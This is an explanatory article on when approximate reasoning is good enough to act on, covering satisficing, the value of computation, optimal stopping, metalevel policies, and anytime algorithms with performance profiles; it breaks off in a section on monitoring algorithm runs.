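# Knowing when approximate reasoning is good enough for safe action

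## What it means for an approximation to be good enough

Approximate reasoning leaves part of a problem uncalculated, by ignoring some possibilities, rounding some quantities, or stopping before comparing every option. In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Outside trivial problems, exact calculation would take longer than the situation allows, so every agent reasons approximately and needs a way to decide when an approximation is good enough to act on. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on this since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly within *bounded rationality*, the study of rational choice by agents with limited time, information and computing power.

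An approximation can be measured against an ideal, the maximization of *expected utility*. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its value to the agent. For example, an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 has an expected utility of 5. Under the classical rule, the agent computes this sum for every available action and takes the action with the largest sum.

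Calculating the best action can be infeasible even when an agent knows every rule of its world. In chess, a program could in principle follow all continuations to the end of the game and pick a move that is certainly best. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), point out that such a program may take 10^50 times too long to choose. Outside board games, the agent must also attach a definite value to each possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know their probabilities, as Herbert Simon explained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). It must also specify exactly what the outcomes are, so, Simon observed, the classical model of rational choice has no room for "unanticipated consequences".

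An agent that cannot calculate everything must choose what to calculate. *Object-level reasoning* is computation about the world that serves to choose an external action: in chess, following a line of play and evaluating the position at its end. *Metareasoning* is computation about which object-level computations to run and when to stop and act: whether to look deeper into the queen sacrifice, switch to the quiet pawn move, or play now. A formula in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) brings out the difference. The classical agent looks for the action *a* with the highest expected utility. The metareasoning agent looks for the computation *c* that makes

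max over *a* of E_c[utility of *a*] − cost(*c*)

as large as possible, where E_c is the expectation under the probabilities that the computation yields. The agent still ends by taking the action that looks best, but it now has to pay for the looking.

### Satisficing and type II rationality

Simon proposed that an agent take the first satisfactory option rather than search for the best one. The agent sets an *aspiration level*, the threshold for what counts as satisfactory, and examines options one at a time until one reaches it. Simon later named this *satisficing*. In his main example, a house seller who receives offers in sequence sets an acceptance price and takes the first offer above it. He also tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight for each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning position and then checking only the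 replies that might spoil it, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Whether an approximation is good enough then depends on how the threshold is set. Simon showed that the house seller can set it optimally by working backwards from the last possible day of sale. The right acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to receive by keeping the house and pricing it optimally from then on. But this calculation requires nearly complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts. Simon wrote that people find this kind of adjustment "good enough".

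Satisficing also has drawbacks. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveller who will book the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has at least three stars and breakfast. She treats a $149 room and a $100 room as equally good, rejects an excellent cheap room six miles away however much it would save her, and ignores any feature she left off her list, such as a rewards programme. A survey of more than sixty years of research, *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs 2022), concludes that the strategy typically does worse than optimization when the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can be highly effective when the agent does not.

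The statistician I. J. Good kept maximization as the standard but changed what the agent maximizes. In 1971 he contrasted ordinary, "type I" rationality with *type II rationality*, which Russell and Subramanian quote him as defining as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II agent keeps thinking as long as the expected benefit outweighs the time and resources used. Simon had already recognized in 1955 that an agent does not generally know what it would take to find better alternatives, which makes this hard to do. He thought his cruder models were useful because of such gaps in knowledge.

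### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian sorted these ideals into four kinds, each of which a chess program can illustrate. *Perfect rationality* is the classical ideal, in which the agent does whatever maximizes expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. The agent need not be omniscient, since it relies on its own probabilities, but it must choose instantly. A perfectly rational chess program would reply at once with the best move.

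An agent has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. There is no time limit, so even a program that takes 10^50 times too long qualifies. Russell and Subramanian argued that much of the theory of artificial intelligence up to their time had aimed at this property, and that builders of working systems had to rely on trial and error as a result.

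*Metalevel rationality* is one reading of Good's type II rationality. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action that the sequence selects. Given a time limit per move, such a chess program would explore exactly those branches of the game tree that lead it to the best move it can reach before the limit. But finding those branches also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) calls this "another perfectly-rational decision problem", so it is the first step of a regress.

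Russell and Subramanian proposed *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better overall in a given range of environments, so a bounded-optimal chess program may still play a poor move in some positions. They argued for judging programs because a designer controls the program, which produces both the actions and the computations.

### Three standards of adequacy

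All four notions describe agents or programs. An agent making a decision has the narrower problem of whether to act on the estimate it has. "Good enough" can mean at least three things here. The names used for them below are not established terms.

Under the *decision standard*, an approximation is adequate if it leads to the same action as exact reasoning would. Suppose an agent estimates action A to be worth 10 and action B to be worth 4, each with an error of at most 2. Then A is worth at least 8 and B at most 6, so A is the better choice and more precision cannot change that.

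Under the *cost standard*, an approximation is adequate if improving it would cost more than the expected gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces a 1967 example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. Because the digit can be calculated, classical theory requires the bettor to compute it, even if computing it costs more than the prize. A bettor who guesses instead will probably be wrong nine times in ten. A wrong guess fails the decision standard but still meets the cost standard. Conversely, an agent that skips an easy, informative check may choose the best action by luck, which meets the decision standard but fails the cost standard.

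Under the *risk standard*, an approximation is adequate if the chance of an unacceptable outcome is shown to be below a set limit. Under a related rule in Simon's 1955 paper, one chooses an action whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory, which amounts to a limit of zero. In a footnote, Simon described giving students and friends a problem in which one option could bring very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to his options and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

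An action that exact reasoning would recommend can still fail the risk standard. Suppose A now gains 40 with probability 99% and loses 2,000 with probability 1%. Its expected utility is 19.6, well above B's 4, so an approximation that selects A meets the decision standard. But if the agent may accept at most a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000, the same approximation fails the risk standard. Conversely, a careless choice of hotel can waste money without posing any significant danger.

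A defender of expected utility will object that the limit is redundant, because if losing 2,000 is a disaster, its utility should already be low enough to count against A. The objection is fair when the agent's probabilities are sound. The case for a separate standard depends on the word "shown", because an agent that works with approximations may have no good grounds for its figure of 1%, or may have no figure at all if it never modelled the possibility.

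### What an error bound leaves out

In the first version of the example, the agent estimated A at 10 and B at 4, with errors of at most 2. If its model omitted a 1% chance that A has a value of −2,000, the expected value of A is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000, or about −10, and the agent should have chosen B. The estimates were still within 2 of the exact values *under the model*, so the approximation met the decision standard there. It also met the cost standard, because further computation with the same model could not have changed the choice and so was not worth any time or effort. More precise estimates would only have made the agent more confident in the wrong action, because the error was in the model.

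A much smaller omission would have been enough to change the choice. On the current estimates, A and B break even when the missing probability is about 0.3%. If A is really worth 8 and B 6, apart from the omitted outcome, 0.1% is enough. A forgotten 1% chance that A *gains* 2,000 would have been harmless, because it would not have changed the choice. Omissions are dangerous when they count against the action the agent already prefers, or in favour of one it has set aside.

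Agents often leave things out of their reasoning on purpose. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described two ways to make a decision problem manageable: find the optimum for a simplified world, or find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He said neither is better in general. His example of the first is a company that must plan production and employment under fluctuating demand. If the planners assume that all costs are quadratic, the optimal rule is linear and easy to compute, but it is exactly optimal only for a world where that assumption holds. The rule depends on future sales only through their expected level, so a remote chance of collapse counts only through its small effect on the average.

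Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of the problem for estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert's calculation yields the probability of a disaster on the condition that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The probability that matters is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in its argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. These inputs are illustrative, but one in a thousand is not a harsh guess for the rate of flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between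 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed arguments are never retracted.

Capable people with every reason to be careful can still leave out something decisive. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Their upper estimate of 8 megatons was the most the model could produce, so calculating more accurately with the same model would not have raised it to 15.

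An approximation may sometimes be adequate. Ord and colleagues grant that no argument can fully allow for its own errors, but point out that a second, independent argument still reduces the chance that every safeguard fails together. How much reassurance an agent needs depends on what it stands to lose.

When should an agent that cannot calculate everything stop reasoning and act? How can it know before acting that its approximation is adequate, especially when a single mistake could be catastrophic? Must a designer build in this judgment, or can the agent learn it? And since the judgment is also approximate reasoning, how does it go wrong?

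## Stopping when further thought costs more than it adds

To apply the cost standard, an agent has to estimate what a computation is worth before running it. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the chosen action from a computation, minus the computation's cost. For a computation *c* it equals

E[max over *a* of U(*a* | result of *c*)] − max over *a* of U(*a*) − cost(*c*).

U(*a*) is the agent's current estimate of the utility of action *a*, and U(*a* | result of *c*) is its estimate once it knows the result of computation *c*. Since the agent does not know the result yet, it averages over the possible results. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should act.

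In a single choice, a calculation is useful only if it might change the action. Suppose an agent estimates action A at 10 and action B at 4. A quick calculation will revise B to either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent would choose A in both cases, so the calculation wastes the resources it uses. A more thorough calculation would revise B to either −6 or 14, again with equal probability. At −6 the agent keeps A and is no better off, but at 14 it switches to B and gains 4. The average gain is 2, so this calculation is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

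B's revised estimates average 4 in both cases, the same as the original estimate. This always holds for an agent with coherent probabilities, because an agent that expected to raise an estimate should have raised it already. In *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, Sezener and Dayan (2020) explain that such an agent still has reason to compute because, although no single estimate rises on average, the highest of the estimates does, and the agent can choose the action with the highest estimate.

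*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that the expected gain from further computation, before subtracting its cost, is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the result and act as it had planned. But the proof uses the agent's own probabilities, so a computation can still move the agent from a good action to a bad one if its model is wrong.

A computation can also be very informative but add almost no value. If two options are almost equally good, a computation can settle which is better, but the agent would have lost almost nothing by guessing. Tuisov constructs problems in which an agent that always picks the most informative computation gets an arbitrarily small fraction of the value it could have had.

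### Early uses in medicine and games

The concept of the value of computation grew out of the theory of the value of information, which Ronald Howard formulated mathematically in 1966 to measure what new information about the world is worth to a decision maker. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good with extending it to reasoning in 1968. Matheson used Howard's theory to put an economic value on analysis and computation. Good independently proposed that a chess program choose which lines to explore by how much each was likely to improve its move.

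In the 1980s a group at Stanford applied the idea to decisions in which delay does harm. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes part of this work, a project called Protos. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she runs a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, she may be hard to wean off a ventilator she didn't need, and a long hospital stay would expose her to pneumonia.

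The assistant should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold:

*p*\* = harm of needless ventilation / (harm of needless ventilation + harm of untreated failure).

If untreated failure is four times as harmful as needless ventilation, for instance, the threshold is 0.2. The assistant then has to compare this threshold with the probability of failure, which depends on a network of 37 linked medical variables that is too interconnected to solve quickly. Horvitz and colleagues split the problem into simpler cases (144 in one version), solved the most probable cases first, and kept an upper and a lower bound on the answer. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time.

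If the bounds are 0.3 and 0.9, the assistant can stop, because every probability between them calls for the ventilator. Suppose instead that they are 0.1 and 0.5. Horvitz and colleagues treated all values between the bounds as equally likely, so the assistant would act on the midpoint, 0.3, and recommend the ventilator. That recommendation would be wrong if the exact probability were below 0.2, which has a one-in-four chance. But most of these errors would be mild, since the two choices are about equally good near the threshold. With the harms assumed above, an instant and perfect calculation would prevent expected harm equal to only about 6% of the harm of one needless ventilation. If waiting for the answer does more expected harm than that, the assistant should recommend the ventilator now.

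Delay changes the threshold for acting as well as the harm from waiting. A ventilator helps less the longer a patient has been in respiratory failure, so *p*\* rises while the assistant computes. Horvitz and Rutledge showed how to represent such changes in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*. In preliminary trials on the intensive-care network, which used sample evidence and assumed utilities and involved no real patients, the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished.

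At Berkeley, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used the same principle to control search in games. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes their ideal program, which repeatedly runs the computation with the highest value until every remaining value is negative, then takes the action that looks best. To make the values calculable, Russell and Wefald had the program compare single computations instead of whole sequences. They also had it evaluate each computation as if the program had to act immediately afterwards, which they called the *single-step assumption*.

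Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat *alpha-beta* search while examining significantly fewer positions. Alpha-beta is a standard method that searches every line of play to a fixed depth, skipping only branches that provably cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

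Russell's follow-up from about 1990, *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, let the program decide position by position what to evaluate, whereas earlier it had to evaluate all the replies to a move together. The program skipped a position as *irrelevant* if no change in that position's value could alter which move currently looked best. Against alpha-beta search six moves deep, it won six games and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323. Eight games are too few to say much about playing strength, but the sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

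### Stopping as a decision problem of its own

The single-step assumption is a shortcut, and to see what it loses one needs the full problem. Hay and colleagues set it out as a *metalevel decision problem*. An agent must pick one of several options of uncertain utility, and before picking it may run computations, such as simulations of how an option would turn out. The problem has these parts:

- The *state* is the list of results the agent has obtained so far.
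- In each state the agent may run one of the available computations or stop.
- A computation adds its result to the list, with a probability that depends on the earlier results.
- Each computation earns a reward of −*c*, its cost. Stopping earns the estimated utility of the option that then looks best.

A *metalevel policy* is a rule that maps each state to a computation or to stopping. Its value is the expected utility of the option the agent finally chooses, minus *c* times the expected number of computations. The optimal policy has the highest value, so it accounts for everything the agent might do after the next computation.

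Hay and colleagues proved a limit on how long the optimal policy computes on average. The *value of perfect information* is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning the true utility of every option for free before choosing. No amount of computing can gain more than that. The optimal policy also does at least as well as stopping at once, so its expected spending cannot exceed its expected gain. Therefore

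expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / *c*.

A rational agent can sometimes put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth, as an example from Hay and colleagues shows. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the agent initially thinks these equally likely. It can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. Occasionally the two counts stay close for so long that the simulations use up more utility than a better choice could add.

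Successes and failures can keep cancelling out. When they are equal in number, the chance that they will be equal again after two more simulations is 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but 4/9 follows from their own probabilities.) The value of perfect information is 1/12, or about 0.083, enough to justify at most 16 simulations. Yet in about one case in 1,500, the count is still level after 18. Those simulations have cost 0.09, more than perfect information was worth at the start, but the agent should still continue because it can't recover that cost and faces exactly the same choice as when it began. No fixed number of simulations is always enough, although the chance of a very long run shrinks exponentially and the agent eventually stops with probability one.

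### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Under a *myopic stopping rule*, an agent stops computing when no single further computation would help enough to justify the time and resources it uses. This is Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption applied to stopping. The rule is easy to calculate, but it can make the agent stop too early when only several computations together could change its decision.

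Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0.7 or a new option whose value is its unknown success rate. The agent initially considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can sample the new option by simulating it once and seeing whether it succeeds, but each sample reduces its payoff by 0.001. After *s* successes in *n* samples, it estimates the success rate as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so its estimate starts at 1/2. One success raises the estimate only to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. Since a single sample cannot change the choice, a myopic agent, which looks only one sample ahead, takes the safe option without sampling.

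Two successes would raise the estimate to 3/4. The agent could sample once, stop after a failure, and sample again after a success. It would get two successes with probability 1/3 and then gain 0.05 by switching to the new option, for an average gain of about 0.0167. This plan takes one sample half the time and two the other half, so its average cost is 0.0015. The net gain is about 0.015, roughly ten times the cost.

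The myopic agent would be willing to sample if it could only get past the first step:

| Results so far | Estimate for the new option | Expected gain from one more sample, before cost | Myopic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | Stop |
| One success | 0.667 | 0.033 | Sample |
| Two successes | 0.75 | 0.025 | Sample |

After two successes the new option is ahead, and a third sample is useful because a failure would send the agent back to the safe option. Adding that third sample to the plan brings the net gain to about 0.023.

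Hay and colleagues proved that if the myopic rule recommends a computation in some state, the optimal policy also computes there, though perhaps it runs a different computation. This is because stopping now cannot be optimal if computing once and then stopping is better. An agent can therefore trust the myopic rule's recommendation to continue, but its recommendation to stop may be premature.

Hay and colleagues also showed that the optimal policy does stop if the myopic rule would stop in the current state *and in every state the agent could reach from it*. In the example, this condition fails at first because the myopic rule would sample after one success. But it must hold eventually, since each new sample moves the estimate less than the one before. A sample is most useful when the estimate is exactly 0.7. After *n* samples, a success would then raise the estimate by 0.3/(*n* + 3), and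 the chance of a success is 0.7, so the expected gain is 0.21/(*n* + 3). Once *n* reaches 207, the gain is no more than the cost of 0.001, and it keeps shrinking. The optimal policy therefore never takes more than 207 samples. On average it takes at most 45, because knowing the success rate exactly would be worth only 0.045.

Unlike the problem with rates of 1/3 and 2/3, this one has a firm cap, because the evidence never returns the agent to its initial beliefs. If 200 samples contain equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent is fairly sure that the success rate is close to a half, and so below 0.7.

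Researchers still use one-step rules. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies one to a planner that predicts the effects of possible actions with a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. The network can refine each prediction up to four times, and a trained component continues while the predicted gain from one more refinement exceeds a set level. The paper's argument for this rule assumes that each refinement helps less than the one before and that all take the same amount of computation. Then, once one refinement isn't worth the computation, no later one is either. Gains don't diminish this way in the sampling example, where the first sample has no benefit by itself but makes the second worthwhile.

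Without diminishing gains, the agent has to compare stopping now with the best way of continuing. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the calculation for a process with a maximum number of steps. Let W be the value of acting after *d* steps, and F the value of being at step *d* and choosing the best time to stop from there on. At the last step F equals W. At any earlier step,

F(*d*) = max{ W(*d*), F(*d* + 1) − *c* }.

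The agent works backwards from the end, much as Simon's house seller does from the last day of sale. Stopping is right only if W(*d*) is at least F(*d* + 1) − *c*. The myopic rule replaces F(*d* + 1) with W(*d* + 1), so it ignores every later opportunity.

### The blinkered policy

With many options and many possible results, working backwards through every combination soon becomes impractical. Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise, the *blinkered policy*. For each option, the agent estimates how much it could gain by running any number of computations about that option alone before acting. It runs the next computation on the most promising option, then reconsiders. The method requires that computations about one option carry no information about the others.

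In the example with the safe option, the blinkered policy is optimal because there is only one option to sample. In general, it does at least as well as the myopic policy. But it can miss a gain that depends on examining two options together, such as when the agent would switch only if the leading option's estimated value fell a little and a rival's rose a little.

The blinkered policy is practical because it splits a large problem into small ones. With 25 options, the agent solves 25 problems, each comparing one uncertain option with a fixed alternative, the best current estimate among the other options. For simulations that succeed or fail, as in the example, the cap on sampling keeps each problem finite. The preparation grows with the square of 1/*c*, so it is worthwhile mainly when each simulation takes a lot of computation or the decision is important. Hay also trained metalevel policies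 from experience in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, and *Learning to select computations* (2017) likewise treats the choice of computations as a learning problem.

### Why bandit rules are the wrong tool

Many game programs chose their simulations by a different method, which came from the theory of *bandit problems*. The name refers to slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many plays, so each play is both a test and a bet. A well-known rule called UCB1 plays the machine with the highest value of

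average payout so far + *C* × √(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the gambler has played that machine, *N* is the total number of plays, and *C* sets how much the rule favours machines it has rarely tried. *Monte Carlo tree search* estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations of the game, and its most popular version, UCT, uses UCB1 at each position to decide which move to simulate next.

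Hay and colleagues argue that UCT applies a bandit rule, UCB1, to something that is not a bandit problem. A gambler who plays a terrible machine loses money, whereas a program that simulates a terrible move loses only computing time. Because UCB1 is designed to collect good payouts along the way, it tests options with low current estimates too rarely. It also has no rule for when to stop, since bandit theory assumes an endless series of plays, while a deliberating agent must at some point act.

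The two problems also differ in structure. In a standard bandit problem with independent machines and steady discounting of future payouts, the gambler can play optimally by scoring each machine on its own record and playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such scores exist in general for choosing computations. In their example, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option 3 has a known value. Learning the value of option 1 or option 2 subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total.

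Suppose the third option is worth 0. The agent favours option 2, which has an average of 1. Looking at option 2 alone cannot change the choice, because even its low value of 0.25 beats the other averages. Looking at option 1 gains 0.25 on average, before any deduction for the computation, since it has an even chance of turning out to be worth 1.5. Now suppose the third option is worth 1. Looking at option 1 still gains 0.25, but looking at option 2 gains 0.375, because the agent can switch to the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25. The best computation therefore depends on the value of the third option, even when the two uncertain options stay the same.

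Hay and colleagues compared the policies on 1,000 trials of a one-shot choice among 25 options with unknown success rates, over a wide range of sampling costs. They scored each policy by how far its chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the cost of sampling. The blinkered policy did significantly better than every other policy. The myopic policy soon stopped improving as the sampling cost fell, because it quickly reached a point where no single sample could change its choice. UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule, so it was also worse at choosing what to sample.

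They then tested the idea on Go. A Go program has no reliable prior probabilities for the value of each move, so they could not use the blinkered policy. Instead they calculated an upper limit on the value of a batch of further simulations. The limit depends on how likely another move is to overtake the current best one, which falls rapidly as the gap between their averages widens and as simulations accumulate. Their program used this rule only to choose the move it was about to play, and used UCT in the rest of the tree. When the estimated value of further simulation fell below a small fixed threshold, the program stopped and saved the unused simulations for later moves.

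On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations allowed per move, the program won 64% of its games against the UCT version of Pachi, a strong Go program of the time. It played 1,000 games at each setting, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but Hay and colleagues had tuned the fixed cost by trial against the same opponent. Saving simulations helped most when the number allowed per move was moderate. When very few were allowed, stopping early led to poor moves, and when a great many were allowed, the saved simulations added little to later moves.

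### Computations that inform later choices

Restricting the rule to the next move leaves out part of a simulation's value. Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. The agent chooses a room and may then keep the money from one box. The rooms are equally good if it must pick the box blindly, but the room with five is better if it can look inside the boxes after entering. For example, if each box is equally likely to hold any amount from $0 to $100, a blind pick is worth $50 on average in either room, while the best of two boxes averages about $67 and the best of five about $83.

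In a game, a simulation that leaves the favoured move unchanged can still be useful if it reveals a better follow-up. An older formula for the value of computation counts only the chance that the favoured first move changes. Sezener and Dayan prove that an agent using this formula can stop before finding the best move, however much computing time it has. They replace the formula with two ways of valuing a move. The *static* value assumes that the agent will learn nothing more before its later choices, and the *dynamic* value assumes that it will learn everything. With any limited amount of further computing, the true value lies between the two.

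Sezener and Dayan tested both versions on a small peg solitaire board. With few simulations, the rule based on static values left the fewest pegs. With many, the dynamic rule matched the best rival method and beat the others. But the calculations behind these rules are slow, and Sezener and Dayan say the rules may be worth using only when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

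## Algorithms that can be interrupted, and predicting how they improve

Many programs keep improving a single answer rather than choosing among separate computations. A route planner, for example, quickly finds a route that visits every address, then shortens it by reordering the stops. An *anytime algorithm* can return an answer whenever the agent stops it, and the quality of that answer tends to rise with time. With such an algorithm, metareasoning means deciding how long to let it run.

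Thomas Dean coined the term "anytime algorithm" in the late 1980s while working on planning under time pressure, according to Zilberstein's *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (1994). Dean developed the idea with Mark Boddy, and Horvitz, one of the researchers behind Protos, developed a nearly identical model called "flexible computation". People had long interrupted programs to abort them or to run something more urgent. With anytime algorithms, users can also interrupt a program because they consider its results "good enough", as Zilberstein puts it. The quality of a result can mean the probability that it is right, its closeness to the exact answer, or its level of detail.

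A *contract algorithm* needs to know its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if the agent cuts it short. Consider a planner that divides a map into squares and finds the best path across them. Smaller squares give a better path but take longer, so the planner has to fix their size at the start, and halfway through it may have no path at all. Contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain. (Much of the literature calls both kinds "anytime" and describes the first kind as "interruptible".)

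### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

In 1991 Russell and Zilberstein gave a simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an anytime one. The agent runs it repeatedly with time budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the last completed run. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends, when the agent has used nearly all of that run's time but does not yet have its result.

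| Length of current run | Time when it ends | Longest run finished before then | Time ÷ length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

If the agent is interrupted just before time 15, for example, it loses the current run, which has used nearly 8 units of time. Another 3 units went to two short runs whose results have been replaced, and 4 went to the run whose result it can use. In general, a run of length 2^k ends at time 2^(k+1) − 1, and the longest run finished before then has length 2^(k−1). The ratio of that time to that length is 4 − 1/2^(k−1), which approaches 4 but never reaches it. An interruption at any time *t* after the first run therefore leaves a result from a run of length at least *t*/4.

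Other growth rates do worse. If each run is *r* times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4.5 for both *r* = 3 and *r* = 1.5 and is smallest at *r* = 2. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, credit Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, with proving that no other sequence of runs on a single processor beats 4. With *m* processors working in parallel, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best achievable ratio is

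(*m* + 1)^((*m* + 1)/*m*) / *m*,

or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

These results assume that a longer run never gives a worse answer and that the agent knows nothing about when the interruption will come. They also concern only the length of the run, not the quality of its answer. If each extra level of depth makes a search take six times as long, having a quarter of the time reduces the depth by at most one level. But if the algorithm needs ten minutes to produce anything useful, the agent may have to wait almost forty. Russell and Subramanian later used the same doubling idea to build programs that suit any deadline.

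### Performance profiles

To decide how long to run an algorithm, an agent needs to predict how the algorithm's answers will improve. A *performance profile* describes how the quality of an algorithm's answers depends on running time. Designers usually build one by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality at regular intervals. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) describes three forms of performance profile.

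Suppose a planner starts with a poor route, worth 0 to a delivery firm. In each minute of computing, it has a 50% chance of finding a good route, worth 100, which it then keeps. The simplest performance profile gives the route's expected value over time, which is 50 after one minute, 75 after two and 87.5 after three.

The second form gives a probability distribution over quality at each time. After one minute, the planner is equally likely to have a poor route or a good one. The average quality is 50, but it would also be 50 if every run produced a route worth exactly 50. The distribution distinguishes these cases, which matters to an agent that can check the route before deciding whether to continue, because checking is useful only if quality varies between runs.

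The third form is conditioned on the quality reached so far. If the route is still poor after two minutes, another minute has a 50% chance of making it good, but if it is already good, another minute won't improve it.

Suppose each minute of computing costs 20 and the firm can wait at most three minutes. An agent that must fix the running time in advance expects a net value of 30 from one minute, 35 from two and 27.5 from three, so it chooses two. An agent that can check the route for free after each minute does better by stopping as soon as the route is good. Working backwards from the last minute, this agent values a poor route at 50 − 20 = 30 with one minute left, 50 + 0.5 × 30 − 20 = 45 with two, and 52.5 with three.

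### Paying to check

Checking an answer is not always free. Finding out whether a route is good might require a traffic simulation, which takes up time or computing power. Hansen and Zilberstein's main contribution was a method for deciding when to check as well as when to stop. Let *q* be the current quality, *t* the time, U the utility of acting, and *C* the cost of a check. The agent chooses an additional running time Δ and whether to check at the end of it. The value of the best choice, V(*q*, *t*), is the larger of

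- the expected value of U(*q*′, *t* + Δ), if it runs for Δ and then acts without checking
- the expected value of V(*q*′, *t* + Δ), minus *C*, if it runs for Δ, checks and decides again

for the best possible Δ. The new quality *q*′ follows the third kind of profile, and choosing Δ = 0 in the first line means stopping now. The agent can solve this by *dynamic programming*, which starts from the last possible moment and works backwards.

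In the route example, let a check cost 11. A good route always means stopping. For a route known to be poor, the values below include only costs still to come:

| Minutes left | Stop now | Best run without a check | Run one minute, then check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 19 | Run one minute and act |
| 2 | 0 | 35 | 34 | Run two minutes and act |
| 3 | 0 | 35 | 36.5 | Run one minute and check |

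The entry of 36.5 is 50 from the even chance of a good route, plus half of the 35 that a poor route is worth with two minutes left, minus 20 for the minute and 11 for the check. Delaying the check until the second minute would yield only 31.5. The best plan is therefore to check once, after one minute. If the route is good, the agent uses it. If not, it runs the planner for the remaining two minutes and acts on the result. If the penalty for a check were below 10, the agent would also check after the second minute, and if it were above 12.5, the agent would never check.

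The agent can compute this policy before the algorithm starts and look up each step during the run, so control takes almost no time. Hansen and Zilberstein also proved that, when checks use no resources, the myopic rule is optimal if improvements shrink as quality rises and each further moment of delay does at least as much harm as the last. Otherwise the rule can stop the algorithm too early, as in the sampling example. Horvitz and John Breese described an algorithm for calculating probabilities. Its expected improvement was flat at first and became substantial only after several steps.

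### Remembering the whole run

The dynamic program is optimal only if the current quality contains all the useful information about what will happen next, and often it does not. Two runs may be at the same quality when one has been improving steadily and the other has made no progress for several minutes. A profile conditioned on current quality alone gives both the same forecast.

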